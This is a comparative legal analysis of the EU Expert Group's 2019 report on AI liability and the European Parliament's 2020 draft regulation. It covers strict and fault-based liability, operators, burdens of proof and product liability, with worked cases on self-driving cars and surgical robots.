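# The EU Expert Group's 2019 Report on AI Liability and the European Parliament's 2020 Resolution: A Comparison

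## The two documents and the ground they share

Civil liability law decides when a person who has suffered harm can make someone else pay for it. In the European Union most of this law is national, and legislators wrote nearly all of it before self-learning software became common. In November 2019 the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, convened by the European Commission, published its recommendations for adapting this law in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution asking the Commission to propose an EU regulation on the same problem, with a full draft attached.

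### Three kinds of liability

Fault liability requires that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly. A cyclist who runs a red light and knocks down a pedestrian is liable because she should have stopped. Strict liability does not require fault. In Germany, the keeper of a car is liable for the harm it does on the road even if nobody drove badly, and many countries treat the owners of animals similarly. Product liability makes producers strictly liable for harm caused by defects in their products. If a new kettle has faulty wiring and burns its buyer, the manufacturer pays however careful it was, but the buyer must prove the defect and that it caused the burn.

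In 2019 only product liability was broadly harmonised in the EU, through the Product Liability Directive of 1985. The expert group noted some narrower common rules on breaches of data protection and competition law, and an EU motor insurance scheme that leaves each state to decide who is liable for a crash. Malta relied on fault for traffic accidents in general, Poland for collisions and Spain for damage to property, while the Italian traffic regime presupposed a driver. A person injured by a driverless car could therefore have quite different claims in different member states.

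### The expert group and its report

The Commission set up the expert group in March 2018 in two formations, one for the Product Liability Directive and one for new technologies. The New Technologies Formation, which wrote the 2019 report, had 16 members, including Christiane Wendehorst, Bernhard Koch and Ugo Pagallo, and met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. The Commission had asked the group whether existing liability rules still gave investors stability and users reason for trust, and, if not, what should change. The members worked with technical specialists on cases involving autonomous cars, smart homes, blockchain, healthcare applications, drones, and algorithmic decisions in finance and elsewhere. Their assignment did not cover contract law or safety standards.

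The Expert Group published 34 numbered key findings on 21 November 2019. The findings cover "emerging digital technologies", which include connected household devices and distributed ledgers as well as AI, and the recommendations address both national and EU law. The report is not binding. The group's members wrote as independent experts, and the Commission disclaimed responsibility for any use of the text.

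### The Parliament's resolution

The resolution has more political weight but is not law either. As a rule, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Parliament, by a majority of its members, to request a proposal. The Commission may decline but must give its reasons, and if it agrees, it need not keep the Parliament's wording. An injured person could therefore never have sued under the articles attached to the resolution. In 2022 the Commission instead proposed a directive on fault-based claims, which it withdrew in 2025.

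Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through committee. In his May 2020 *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime*, Voss found the "legal gap" in claims against those who put AI-systems to use, whom he called deployers and the final text calls operators. A bystander injured in a public place has no contract with the deployer and can rarely prove fault. Voss wanted to close that gap and otherwise leave liability law mostly alone. He complained that people too often single out the risks of AI, and he asked for a five-year transition period in which industry could keep innovating under the old rules. "We're not pushing for revolution," he said in a Parliament article carried in WiredGov's *AI rules* (2020). He was more urgent before the plenary vote, when Agence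 Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* quotes him as warning that "our economic survival is at stake".

The legal affairs committee led the work, with shadow rapporteurs from six other political groups and opinions from the committees on the internal market and on transport. Parltrack, a website that follows parliamentary files, lists 588 amendments. The committee agreed on compromise amendments before it approved the report, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence*. One substantial change concerned the backend operator, such as the company that updates a car's software. Voss had left this operator to product liability, but the final draft regulation covers it wherever the Product Liability Directive does not. The plenary adopted the resolution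 on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary.

### The economic estimate

Members also had an added-value assessment, which the Parliament's in-house research service published on 25 September 2020 and which is quoted in Maéva EB's *EPRS's New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI*. The service estimated that EU action on liability could add €54.8 billion to the EU economy by 2030 through more research and development in AI, and about €498.3 billion if broader effects were included.

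Civile.it's *Dossier sulle responsabilità da Intelligenza artificiale* (2020) reproduces the description of the method. The researchers first estimated the net benefit from additional investment in research and development, then added the value of fewer accidents, health and environmental effects, tax revenue and gains to users. As a baseline, they assumed that member states would legislate separately. For the legal comparison, they collected the rules of 19 member states and found that they differed greatly.

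Nearly nine tenths of the larger figure comes from the second step. The model drew on two earlier studies that its own researchers called "very partial". One, by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2018), covered only driverless vehicles and estimated that adopting them five years sooner would be worth roughly €148 billion. The other dealt mainly with research and development. The researchers therefore described their 2020 results as preliminary. Later uses of the estimate have tended to omit that qualification. For example, CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, repeats the €498.3 billion without it. The estimate compares EU action with national action, so it gives no reason to prefer the Parliament's articles to the experts' recommendations.

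### Where the two texts agree

Both bodies thought existing law was good enough to keep. The expert group found that national regimes ensure "at least basic protection" of victims, and in finding 4 it called for "adaptations and amendments". In paragraph 6 of the resolution, the European Parliament saw no need for "a complete revision of the well-functioning liability regimes". The experts were less satisfied with those regimes. In finding 2 they wrote that changes that are gradual individually add up to disruption. In finding 3 they listed ways in which present law can fail: the loss may not fall on the person who controlled the risk or profited from it, a lawsuit may cost too much to be worth bringing, and a victim may receive less than after an equivalent accident with conventional technology. The Parliament addressed this last concern by adopting the principle that people should have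 the same protection whether or not AI caused the harm.

The two documents give nearly the same reasons why claims are hard to prove. Finding 1 of the Expert Group's report lists complexity, opacity, openness to later input, autonomy, limited predictability, dependence on data and vulnerability to attack. For example, a pedestrian might be hit by a driverless car that was exchanging data with other cars, the road infrastructure and several cloud services, and whose software had changed through self-learning since it left the factory. She would have to find out which of these things went wrong and who is liable. The experts thought that victims might not even recognise the technology as a possible cause. The Parliament feared in recital H that identifying the person in control could become "extremely expensive or even impossible".

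The Parliament's text moved closer to the experts' report as it was revised. Voss's draft named five features of AI-systems, and the adopted paragraph 6 adds modification through updates, self-learning and the "multitude of actors involved", all of which figure in the experts' analysis. Recital 7 of the draft regulation also gained a warning that the allocation of liability could be "unfair or inefficient", a phrase from the experts' executive summary.

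Both documents respond to the problem of proof by focusing on who controls the risk rather than on how the machine works inside. In finding 10, the experts placed strict liability on the person who controls the risk of operating a technology and benefits from it. They argued partly from fairness and partly from economics, because the person in control can usually prevent or insure the harm at the lowest cost. In paragraph 10, the European Parliament justified the operator's liability by control over a risk, "comparable to an owner of a car". Voss had written "a car or pet", but the committee removed the reference to a pet. Neither body assumed that only the owner has control, since a company that keeps changing a car's software may have more control than the person who enters the destination.

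Both texts keep producers under product liability. Finding 13 of the expert report gives product liability a "key role" for defective products, including digital ones, and in paragraph 8 of its resolution the Parliament wanted to keep using the Product Liability Directive against producers of defective AI-systems. An injured person may thus have one claim against the producer for a defect and another against the operator. Both bodies also recognised that the directive needed work. Its drafters had in mind physical goods that a producer sells once and then no longer controls, so it was doubtful whether software counted as a product, and the directive did not cover defects introduced by later updates. The experts proposed that the producer remain liable for later defects as long as it controls the updates. The Parliament left the question of digital content to the Commission, though in firmer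 terms than Voss, who had spoken of changing the directive only "if" changes proved necessary.

### The end of "electronic personality"

If liability follows human control, there is little reason to hold the machine itself liable. The Parliament was less sure of this in February 2017, when its resolution on robotics asked the Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots, "possibly applying electronic personality". The expert group recalled that even this tentative proposal had proved highly controversial, and in finding 8 it rejected electronic personality for the purposes of liability.

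The experts gave two main reasons against making autonomous systems legal persons. First, harm from even a fully autonomous system can generally be traced to a risk that an existing person or company can answer for. Where it cannot, they preferred new laws directed at people to a new category of legal person. Second, a right to damages is worth only as much as the defendant's assets, and a robot has none unless somebody provides them. If the law made a driverless car liable in place of its operator, someone would have to pay for its insurance or give it funds. If the funds ran short, the victim's compensation would be capped, and the victim would go after whoever benefited from the car, much as creditors try to reach the people behind an insolvent company. If the funds were sufficient, the victim would be no better off than under ordinary liability and insurance, and the car's legal personality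 would be a formality. A car that earned its own assets would raise further questions about its capacity to own property and make contracts.

This argument seems strong within the limits the experts set. They saw "currently no need" for such a status and took no position on whether an AI might one day sit on a company board.

In 2020 the European Parliament came to agree with the experts, in nearly the same words. Paragraph 7 of its resolution states that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". It gives the first of the experts' two reasons, that harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Voss had called the whole discussion "obsolete" because modern AI is far from the conscious robots of science fiction. That is a weaker reason, since companies are not conscious either and have long had legal personality. The point about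 assets is the stronger argument against giving it to a car.

### Guidance and regulation

Despite this agreement, the two texts would have changed the law in very different ways. The experts offered legislators a range of options and thought no single solution could fit every risk. They believed most member states could implement the recommendations on operators largely by extending their existing strict liability schemes. They were also wary of piecemeal harmonisation, because experience with the Product Liability Directive had shown that common rules on a few points do not always produce common results. Under this approach, an injured person's position would still have depended on the country unless the EU acted.

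The European Parliament insisted in paragraph 5 of its resolution that the new rules "should only take the form of a regulation". An EU directive sets goals that each member state writes into its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly in every national court. Recital 24 of the draft regulation calls for full harmonisation, and Article 4 would have overridden national laws where they conflicted with the regulation over which AI-systems are subject to strict liability. Harmonisation would still have been incomplete, because for AI-systems outside the high-risk list, national law would have continued to determine how much victims receive and how long they have to sue.

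The draft regulation would also have harmonised liability rules only for AI, which fits poorly with the experts' finding 5, that comparable risks call for similar liability regimes. Two drones of the same weight, one steering itself and one flown remotely by a pilot, can do the same damage to a person on the ground, yet only the victim of the first would have had a claim under the draft regulation. However, Episcopo and a co-author (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, objected that the experts had grouped together too diverse a set of applications. A law confined to AI avoids some of this problem, although the Parliament's definition of an AI-system was itself broad.

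Calls for a regulation continued after the draft lapsed. When the Commission announced in 2025 that it would drop its AI Liability Directive, CEPS argued that only a regulation could spare companies and claimants 27 different national regimes. That July, Bertolini's study for the same legal affairs committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), again recommended harmonised strict liability for high-risk systems, this time with a single responsible operator.

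## Strict liability: which systems and which operators

Strict liability can make people pay for harm even when they did nothing wrong, so a legislator has to decide which systems are dangerous enough to justify it and who should be liable for them. The expert group and the Parliament gave different answers to both questions.

### The danger that justifies strict liability

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies based strict liability on whether a technology may typically cause significant harm, comparable to the harm from things that already carry strict liability. It did not regard novelty as a reason for strict liability. Significance depends on how often harm might occur and how severe it could be. Finding 9 mentions operation in "non-private environments", and for the time being the experts had in mind mainly things that move in public, such as vehicles, drones, and delivery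 or cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed, though they gave no figures for either.

The Expert Group doubted that strict liability suits smart home appliances, or surgical and industrial robots that stay in one place. A stationary robot endangers few people, and they usually have another route to compensation, such as a patient's contract with the hospital or a factory worker's compensation scheme. That reasoning no longer applies once a machine leaves its confined setting. In one of the experts' examples, faulty sensors send a robot carrying heavy parts out of its factory and into a passer-by on the street, who should be able to claim from the factory without proving fault.

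Article 3 of the European Parliament's draft regulation starts from a similar idea. It defines high risk as a significant potential, in an AI-system operating autonomously, to cause harm in a manner that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Whether the potential is significant depends on the severity and likelihood of harm, the degree of autonomy and the context. Voss had written "impossible to predict in advance", which on a strict reading might exclude driverless cars, since some of them will predictably hit pedestrians. According to Recital 13, the harm is random because most of the potential victims are unknown when the system starts up. This is true of people on a public square but not of a surgical patient, who has normally consented. The Parliament would therefore probably also have excluded the surgical robot, though for a different reason.

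The draft regulation goes further than the experts by covering "virtual" activity. Software with no physical effect on anyone could in principle be subject to strict liability, even for significant immaterial harm, provided the harm led to a verifiable economic loss. Wendehorst objected to this in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter written mostly in 2021. Suppose recruitment software advises against a candidate, who then misses out on the job and its income. If liability depends only on causation, he can claim even though the advice was sound and nobody discriminated against him. The example assumes that the list of high-risk systems includes recruitment software, but the objection is persuasive because being turned down for a job, unlike being run over, does not in itself violate a person's rights.

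### The blank annex

Under Article 4 of the European Parliament's draft, strict liability would apply only to systems listed in an exhaustive annex, so a court would not apply the definition of high risk directly. The annex would also name the critical sectors where people use these systems. The Commission would review the annex at least every six months, with help from a standing committee of national experts and stakeholders. It could amend the annex by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block.

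The Parliament adopted a blank annex, but its draft report of May 2020, by Voss, had listed five types of system. Under transport it named unmanned aircraft, vehicles with automation levels 4 and 5, and autonomous traffic management systems. A level 4 car drives itself under set conditions without needing a human to take over, and a level 5 car does so everywhere. Under "assistance" the draft named autonomous robots and autonomous devices for cleaning public places. The EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020) quotes Voss using the same kinds of machine, self-driving cars and parcel delivery drones, to explain his plan to the public.

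This list resembles the experts' examples but was poorly drafted. A footnote called for the level of detail found in EU rules on vehicle approval, yet "autonomous robots" could mean almost anything. The entry for drones had no minimum weight. The runaway factory robot might have fallen outside the list, because carrying parts around a factory is not obviously "assistance". According to Wendehorst, the annex met heavy resistance because of its inconsistencies, and agreeing on a better one may have proved too difficult. It also seemed sensible to wait for the list of high-risk systems in the Commission's coming AI Act. The annex was empty when the resolution was adopted, so the Parliament's strict liability regime would not have applied to any system until the annex was filled in.

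Even with a full annex, a year might have passed between a system's first accidents and strict liability, because reviews could be six months apart and an amendment would take effect six months after its adoption. In paragraph 21 of the resolution, the European Parliament tried to close this gap by proposing strict liability for any system that the Commission had not yet assessed if it caused repeated incidents with serious harm. If the Commission then added the system to the list, the change should apply retroactively from the first proven incident.

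The draft articles do not contain the exception in paragraph 21. Article 8 subjects every unlisted system to fault liability, with a presumption of fault, so a court applying it would have had no basis for the exception. A drawback of the exception is that an operator could become strictly liable for an accident that happened when the law required only care and did not require insurance. The exception also would not help the victims of a system that the Commission had assessed and decided not to list.

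### The line between high and low risk

When the AI Act of 2024 was still a proposal, Wendehorst warned against using its list of high-risk systems to fill the blank annex. The Act requires precautions against unsafe products, whereas strict liability is for things that do significant or frequent harm even when nobody is careless and nothing is defective. A robot vacuum cleaner might need an outside safety check under EU product rules, but it rarely injures anyone. If a retirement home lets one roam unsupervised where residents may trip over it, the home has been careless. She thought that making every office with such a vacuum cleaner buy liability insurance would benefit only insurers.

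Conversely, many of the machines that pose the greatest physical danger, such as cars and aircraft, fall mainly under separate safety legislation. Wendehorst therefore wanted a list specifically for liability. The list might include large cleaning or mowing robots in public places, ideally whether a computer or a human steers them.

Bertolini raised a different objection in the 2025 study, that the AI Act's categories rest on policy choices rather than measured risk. Two similar industrial robots can therefore be classified differently. A provider can also document why it considers its system not to be high-risk, and a judge hearing an accident claim years later might have to decide whether the provider was right before knowing which liability rule applies. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* describes the study as adopting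 the AI Act's concept of high risk. Bertolini accepted that concept to keep EU law coherent, but recommended a mechanism to certify the classification so that judges would not have to decide it.

The study also opposes special liability rules for the remaining AI systems. The AI Act defines AI broadly enough to include a smart toothbrush, so as AI spreads, a regime for "all other AI" could displace much of ordinary national liability law. Bertolini made the same criticism of the Parliament's draft, which sets up such a regime in Article 8.

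The uncertainty seems a greater problem for the experts' test than for an exhaustive list. Somebody would have to turn "a certain minimum weight" into a number before the owner of a delivery robot could know whether he was strictly liable. Under Voss's annex, the owner of a level 4 car would have known at once. But that certainty requires an arbitrary boundary. A level 3 car also drives itself at times but relies on a human to take over when asked, and a pedestrian hit by one in self-driving mode would have had no strict liability claim under the regulation.

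### One operator or all of them

The experts discussed at length whether strict liability should fall on a machine's owner or its producer. Human error used to cause most car accidents, but with self-driving cars most will come from technical failures, which the producer is better placed to prevent. However, the owner still decides when and where to use the car and benefits from the journey. If the producer had to insure against every accident, it would pass the premiums on to buyers anyway.

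The experts settled on the more flexible concept of the operator, which depends on control and benefit. Control can mean anything from switching a machine on to determining what it does. Wendehorst writes that she developed the distinction between frontend and backend operators that the experts then used. The frontend operator, such as the owner of a self-driving car, primarily decides on its use. The backend operator continuously defines the car's features and provides essential support, for example by supplying cloud navigation, updating the software and deciding when the car needs maintenance. The backend operator benefits from service fees, data from the car, or a purchase price that reflects years of expected use. In a robotaxi service, one company may be both operators.

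Article 3 of the European Parliament's draft adopts this division but defines it more loosely. A frontend operator need only have "a degree of control" over a risk and benefit from the operation. Read literally, this might include a robotaxi passenger who types in a destination. Recital 10 suggests otherwise, because it describes the frontend operator as the person who generally appears to be primarily deciding on the system's use. The definition of the backend operator does not mention benefit.

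The two bodies disagreed about liability when there are several operators. In finding 11, the experts placed strict liability on the operator with more control over the risk. They chose control as the measure because benefit is often hard to quantify. They thought the legislator should ideally name the liable operator in advance. For level 4 and 5 cars, this could be the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. Where several companies provide backend services, the law would have to designate one of them for each car. Without such a rule, an injured pedestrian would have to work out which of two operators had more control over the car, and might sue the wrong one.

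The European Parliament chose joint and several liability. Under Article 11, an injured pedestrian could claim her full losses from any operator, and under Article 12, an operator who had paid her in full could recover from the others according to their degrees of control. If her losses are €100,000 and a court attributes 80% of the control to a software company and 20% to the car's owner, she can collect the whole sum from the owner, who can claim €80,000 back from the company. If the company is bankrupt, the owner bears that €80,000 too. Voss's draft would have divided the cost equally among those liable by default.

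Joint liability is better for the victim than an open-ended comparison of control, because the operators dispute their shares only after the victim is paid. It is not clearly better than the experts' preferred solution, a single operator named by law. Bertolini also favours a single operator, who would pay the victim, build the cost into prices and insurance, and seek recourse from others along the value chain. The study otherwise treats the Parliament's draft as the only legislative text so far to put the experts' approach to strict liability into practice. If the named operator has adequate insurance, adding a second defendant does little to help the victim and creates a good deal of litigation for the other parties.

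### Defences

The experts did not draft a list of defences. In Finding 12, they say that existing defences may need to be reconsidered where they presuppose human control. Some national traffic laws, for instance, excuse the liable person if the accident was unavoidable. That defence, like the requirement of a driver, does not suit a car whose "driver" is in effect a passenger.

Article 4 of the European Parliament's draft is more definite. An operator of a high-risk AI-system cannot escape liability by showing that he was careful or that the system acted autonomously. Apart from the victim's own conduct, his only complete defence is force majeure, broadly an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. Under Article 10, the victim's conduct can reduce the claim, and it defeats the claim if she alone is to blame. Voss would also have denied compensation to a victim who was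 "predominantly" responsible, so the final text is more favourable to, for example, a pedestrian who stepped into the road without looking.

The draft does not define force majeure, but an operator's argument that a cyberattack qualifies should probably fail. Under Article 8, even the operator of an unlisted system has to pay for harm caused by a hacker's interference if the hacker is untraceable or has no money, and it would be strange to treat the operator of a more dangerous system more leniently.

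### A self-driving car injures a pedestrian

Suppose that a privately owned level 4 car, whose maker regularly updates its software, hits a pedestrian on a crossing, and that the annex to the draft regulation includes such cars, as Voss's did. With the blank annex, the pedestrian would have no strict liability claim under the regulation.

Under the experts' approach, the car easily meets the test for strict liability, and who is liable depends mainly on who has more control. The owner chose the journey, but the maker's software set the route and speed, and the maker also handles maintenance. The experts thought that in such a case the producer may be "the much more appropriate person to be liable". If the legislator agreed, the pedestrian could claim from the maker and would have to prove only that the car's operation caused her injury. If the law instead made the owner strictly liable, he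 would have to pay her, but he could recover some or all of the cost from the maker if a defect caused the accident.

Under the European Parliament's draft, the owner of a self-driving car that injures a pedestrian is a frontend operator and strictly liable, even if he was asleep in the back seat. The maker is a backend operator, which would ordinarily make it jointly liable with him, but under Article 11 a backend operator that qualifies as a producer under the Product Liability Directive is subject to that directive instead. The definition of an operator in Article 3 supports this reading. The pedestrian would therefore have to prove a defect to recover from the maker, and so would the owner if he sought to recover from the maker after paying her in full.

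Joint liability under the Parliament's resolution therefore does not apply when the company that built the car also updates it, which is likely to be a common arrangement. If a separate software company provided the updates and did not count as a producer, it would share strict liability with the owner.

The result changes again if the maker keeps the car and runs it as a robotaxi. The maker is then both the producer and the only operator, and Article 11 gives the regulation priority over the directive, so the pedestrian could claim from the maker without proving a defect. The same software and the same injury would lead to a different claim against the same company because it did not sell the car, which is hard to justify. The priority rule is also unclear, because Article 2 leaves product liability claims intact.

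The pedestrian would probably receive compensation under either text, because the draft regulation requires operators of listed systems to carry insurance. The choice mainly affects who bears the cost of an accident when no defect can be proved. The Parliament justified its focus on the operator partly by saying that the operator will often be the first person the victim can identify, and a car's owner is easier to find than whoever wrote its braking software. But the owner can do little to improve that software. If liability is meant to give people a reason to prevent accidents, as both bodies thought, the experts' solution is better here.

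### Producers and the 2024 directive

The experts wanted product liability to cover digital products because digital content now does much of what physical parts did in 1985. A faulty navigation service should therefore be treated as a defective product, just as a faulty brake is. The producer should be liable for defective updates and for failing to supply updates that safety required. Finding 15 would shift the burden of proof to the producer where proving a defect would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim.

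The Expert Group also wanted to abolish the development risk defence for these technologies. This defence excuses a producer if scientific knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. The group thought the defence unfair where a producer could foresee that a self-learning product might develop in unexpected ways.

The 2024 Product Liability Directive adopts much of this. It treats software as a product and software developers as manufacturers, and it covers digital services that a product needs to work, such as the supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A manufacturer that keeps control of a product after sale can be liable for defects that arise from later updates, or from the lack of updates needed for safety. Courts assessing whether a product is defective must also consider its ability to continue learning.

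However, the directive keeps the development risk defence, although member states may exclude it under certain conditions. It also still requires a defect. Bertolini considers this a serious weakness, arguing that the old directive compensated few victims and that the new one improves the procedure but keeps the basic rule. The European Parliament, by contrast, stated in paragraph 8 of its resolution that the old directive had been effective for more than 30 years.

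Once software developers count as manufacturers, most companies that update a car's software are producers. Had the draft regulation become law, claims against them would have fallen under product liability through Article 11. The Parliament seems to have intended this, since it asked in paragraph 8 for the revised concept of producer to include backend operators. Strict liability that did not require a defect would then have applied mostly to frontend operators, including private car owners.

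The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A pedestrian hit by a car because of a faulty update can rely on it if the car was placed on the market after that date. Otherwise, the 1985 directive governs her claim against the maker, and it is unclear how that directive applies to software and later changes to a product. If she cannot prove a defect, the law of the country where the car hit her determines whether she has a strict liability claim.

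## Fault and proof when strict liability does not apply

Most AI-systems would fall outside strict liability under both texts. A person harmed by one would usually have to rely on fault, which both bodies said can be difficult to prove. The experts offered several aids to proof for courts to use as the case required, while the Parliament relied mainly on one rule, a presumption of fault for every unlisted system.

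### Duties of care

Under finding 16 of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, operators should choose a system that suits the task and their skills, monitor it and maintain it. A retailer who keeps flying delivery drones in a foreseeable storm is at fault if the wind brings one down on a passer-by, and may also be strictly liable. Finding 17 adds duties for producers, because operators find it harder to acquire the right skills as technology advances. The experts gave the example of an autopilot that could, in very rare circumstances, crash the plane unless the pilot disabled it. The airline should train its pilots for this, but the manufacturer should first warn the airline and possibly offer the training. Producers should also keep monitoring their products after sale for problems such as new malware.

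Article 8 of the European Parliament's draft regulation lists almost the same duties for operators. According to Recital 18, how much care a court can expect depends on the likely harm and on whether the operator is a consumer or a professional. The court should also consider that the operator may know little about the algorithm.

### Who has to prove fault

Finding 27 would shift the burden of proving fault to the defendant only if the victim has proved that the technology caused the harm and proving fault would be disproportionately difficult and costly. It is usually easy to establish how a conventional tool should work and what went wrong, but with a new technology, if no statute sets the standard of care, the victim must first persuade the court what careful use would have looked like. The experts thought a clear rule would make court decisions more predictable, but "disproportionately"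 is not very clear, and the victim might not learn who had to prove fault until the case was well under way.

Article 8 avoids this uncertainty because it presumes fault whether or not fault would be hard to prove. The operator escapes liability if he proves that somebody or something activated the system without his knowledge, although he had taken all reasonable and necessary measures to prevent this. He also escapes liability if he proves due diligence, which means that he selected a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. On a literal reading, a café owner who skipped one update to his serving robot could lose this defence even if the update had nothing to do with the accident. As with listed systems, the operator cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but he is not liable for harm caused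 by force majeure.

The draft is stricter than the experts' report about hacking. In paragraph 9 of the resolution, the European Parliament considered existing fault liability mostly sufficient because a hacker is plainly at fault. But if the hacker cannot be traced or cannot pay, Article 8 seems to make the operator pay even if he took every care. This would be strict liability, although the chapter is about fault. The owner of a hacked robot lawnmower, for example, could be liable in this way but would have no duty to insure. The experts proposed no such rule, though they considered compensation funds for claims that victims cannot enforce.

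### Proving what caused the harm

The experts kept the general rule that the victim must prove causation, but finding 26 lists factors that may justify easing that burden. They include how likely it is that the technology contributed, whether it had a known defect, whether anyone can reconstruct its processes afterwards, who can obtain and understand the data, and how serious the harm is.

In the Expert Group's example, a retailer's small delivery robot injures a pedestrian and nobody can establish why. The retailer may have missed an update, or an employee may have overloaded the robot. A hacker may also have taken control, teenagers may have jumped on it for fun, or a roof tile may have hit it. If a court puts the missed update at 35% and the overloading at 30%, neither is more likely than not, but the causes attributable to the retailer total 65%. The retailer would then probably have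 to prove that none of them triggered the accident. The experts suggested 50% as a possible threshold for shifting the burden of proof.

Finding 29 covers a similar problem involving several companies. If a smart alarm fails during a burglary, the fault may lie in the alarm, the smart home system or the software platform that connects them. If the suppliers cooperate under contracts and the homeowner can show that the failure arose somewhere in their joint product, she could hold all of them liable without identifying the faulty part.

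The experts also wanted producers to build in logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. This would apply where the records are typically essential for explaining an accident and the burden of logging is proportionate. They thought self-driving cars should have it but a talking doll should not, because recording a child's conversations would do more harm than good. Under finding 22, if the records are missing or the defendant refuses reasonable access, the court presumes that they would have proved the victim's point. Suppose two self-driving cars collide after exchanging signals about which should go first, and the owner of one refuses to hand over her car's data. The court presumes that her car signaled the other to go and then went itself. If her car never recorded the data, she still has to pay, but she can recover the money from its producer.

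Article 8 does not make causation easier to prove. This may not matter to the pedestrian hit by the delivery robot, since the robot plainly hit her and the retailer would have to prove that he had been careful. But if a house burns down and a smart oven is only one possible cause, presuming that the oven's operator was careless does not help the victim show that the oven started the fire. She could ask the producer for information, because Article 8 requires producers to cooperate with victims and operators "to the extent warranted by the significance of the claim". Article 10 would let her use the system's data as evidence. But the draft contains no general duty to record such data and no presumption against a producer who refuses to cooperate. The experts' logging rule is much stronger, because it creates a presumption against a party that withholds the data.

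### Safety rules and certification

Breaking a safety rule can also shift the burden of proof under the experts' scheme. Suppose a hacker enters a home network in a way typical of poorly secured household devices, and the owner shows that her smart kettle breached a cybersecurity rule. Under finding 24, the kettle's producer would have to prove that the hacker got in through a different device. This applies only to rules adopted by lawmakers, not to industry's own technical standards.

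The Expert Group also considered the opposite rule, a presumption in favour of those who comply. It rejected this because the technology changes quickly and providers should react to new threats faster than rulemakers can. A company could follow last year's rules and still ignore a danger it knew about.

Under Recital 18 of the European Parliament's draft, by contrast, the court should presume that an operator took due care in selecting a system if he chose one certified under a voluntary scheme like the one the Commission was then planning. The recital contains similar presumptions for an operator who proves that he regularly monitored the system and reported irregularities to the manufacturer, and for one who installed all available updates. Together these presumptions cover most of the due diligence defence.

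The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the experts were thinking mainly of providers, who can follow new threats. A café owner cannot inspect a robot's software and may have nothing better than a certificate to rely on. The presumption is harder to defend for a large hospital with its own technical staff. A certificate also cannot show that a system suits a particular task, and Article 8 requires the operator to choose one that does.

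### The surgical robot

In the experts' example, a hospital uses an AI-driven surgical robot and takes every possible precaution, but the robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen and injures a patient. The hospital is not at fault, and the experts doubted that strict liability suits stationary surgical robots. Finding 18 would still make the hospital liable, because it extends vicarious liability to machines that replace human helpers. A hospital that is liable for its surgeon's mistakes should not be able to avoid liability by using a robot instead.

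In many countries, vicarious liability requires the helper to have misbehaved, so a court would need a standard for judging the robot. The Expert Group discussed this in some depth without reaching a final conclusion. It was most convinced by the approach in finding 19, which applies the human standard until machines become better than people at preventing harm, and then compares the robot with others that the hospital could be expected to use. A cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made clearly counts as misconduct. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, the court has to decide whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, much as it might ask whether the hospital needed a better X-ray machine. As robots improve, vicarious liability would therefore depend more and more on the hospital's own care. An outright malfunction would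 presumably fail either test.

If the annex did not list such robots, the hospital could avoid liability under Article 8 of the European Parliament's draft by proving that it had chosen a suitable robot, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates. Article 2 would leave the patient's other claims intact. She might sue the hospital under her treatment contract, but national law would determine whether she had to prove fault. She might also bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, but she would have to prove a defect, and the manufacturer might argue that nobody could have discovered it. Recital 17 leaves room for stricter national laws, which could help her in some countries.

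This result conflicts with the Parliament's own principle that people should have the same protection whether or not AI caused the harm. A patient injured by a surgeon's careless cut could usually claim compensation from the hospital, while the patient injured by the robot might have no successful claim against anyone. The experts' solution is better here, although her rights would still vary with each country's rules on vicarious liability.

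### The objection to rules of evidence

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the experts relied too heavily on rules of evidence. Tests such as "disproportionate difficulties" are vague, and courts in different countries would apply them differently. A victim who no longer has to prove a defect may still have to prove that it caused her injury. Log files do not help much on their own, because she needs an engineer to find and interpret the relevant parts. A company could avoid any presumption against it by handing over all its data, and the victim could still be unable to afford a lawsuit. Proving that a product breached a safety rule can be just as expensive.

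Bertolini and Episcopo also questioned why the victim should have to prove causation and fault at all. They preferred to hold one clearly identified person strictly liable, under rules designed separately for each type of technology.

The best reply is that strict liability does not do away with problems of proof. If it is unclear whether a drone started a fire, the victim needs evidence of causation under any regime, and the experts' factors and logging rule would help her. Bertolini and Episcopo themselves suggested a rule about proof, under which the law would presume defect and causation and let the defendant disprove them.

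The objection is convincing for small claims, since nobody will hire an engineer over a €300 carpet ruined by a cleaning robot. Article 8 would serve the carpet's owner better than finding 27, because its presumption applies automatically. But no rule of evidence, including that presumption, can help the surgical robot's patient if the hospital was careful.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive*, proposed in September 2022, was more modest than either text. It would have kept national definitions of fault and required the victim to prove fault. The Commission avoided reversing the burden of proof because it feared that greater liability risks might hamper innovation. In its public consultation, which drew 233 responses, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with mandatory insurance, but most businesses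 thought strict liability disproportionate and warned against a complete shift in the burden of proof.

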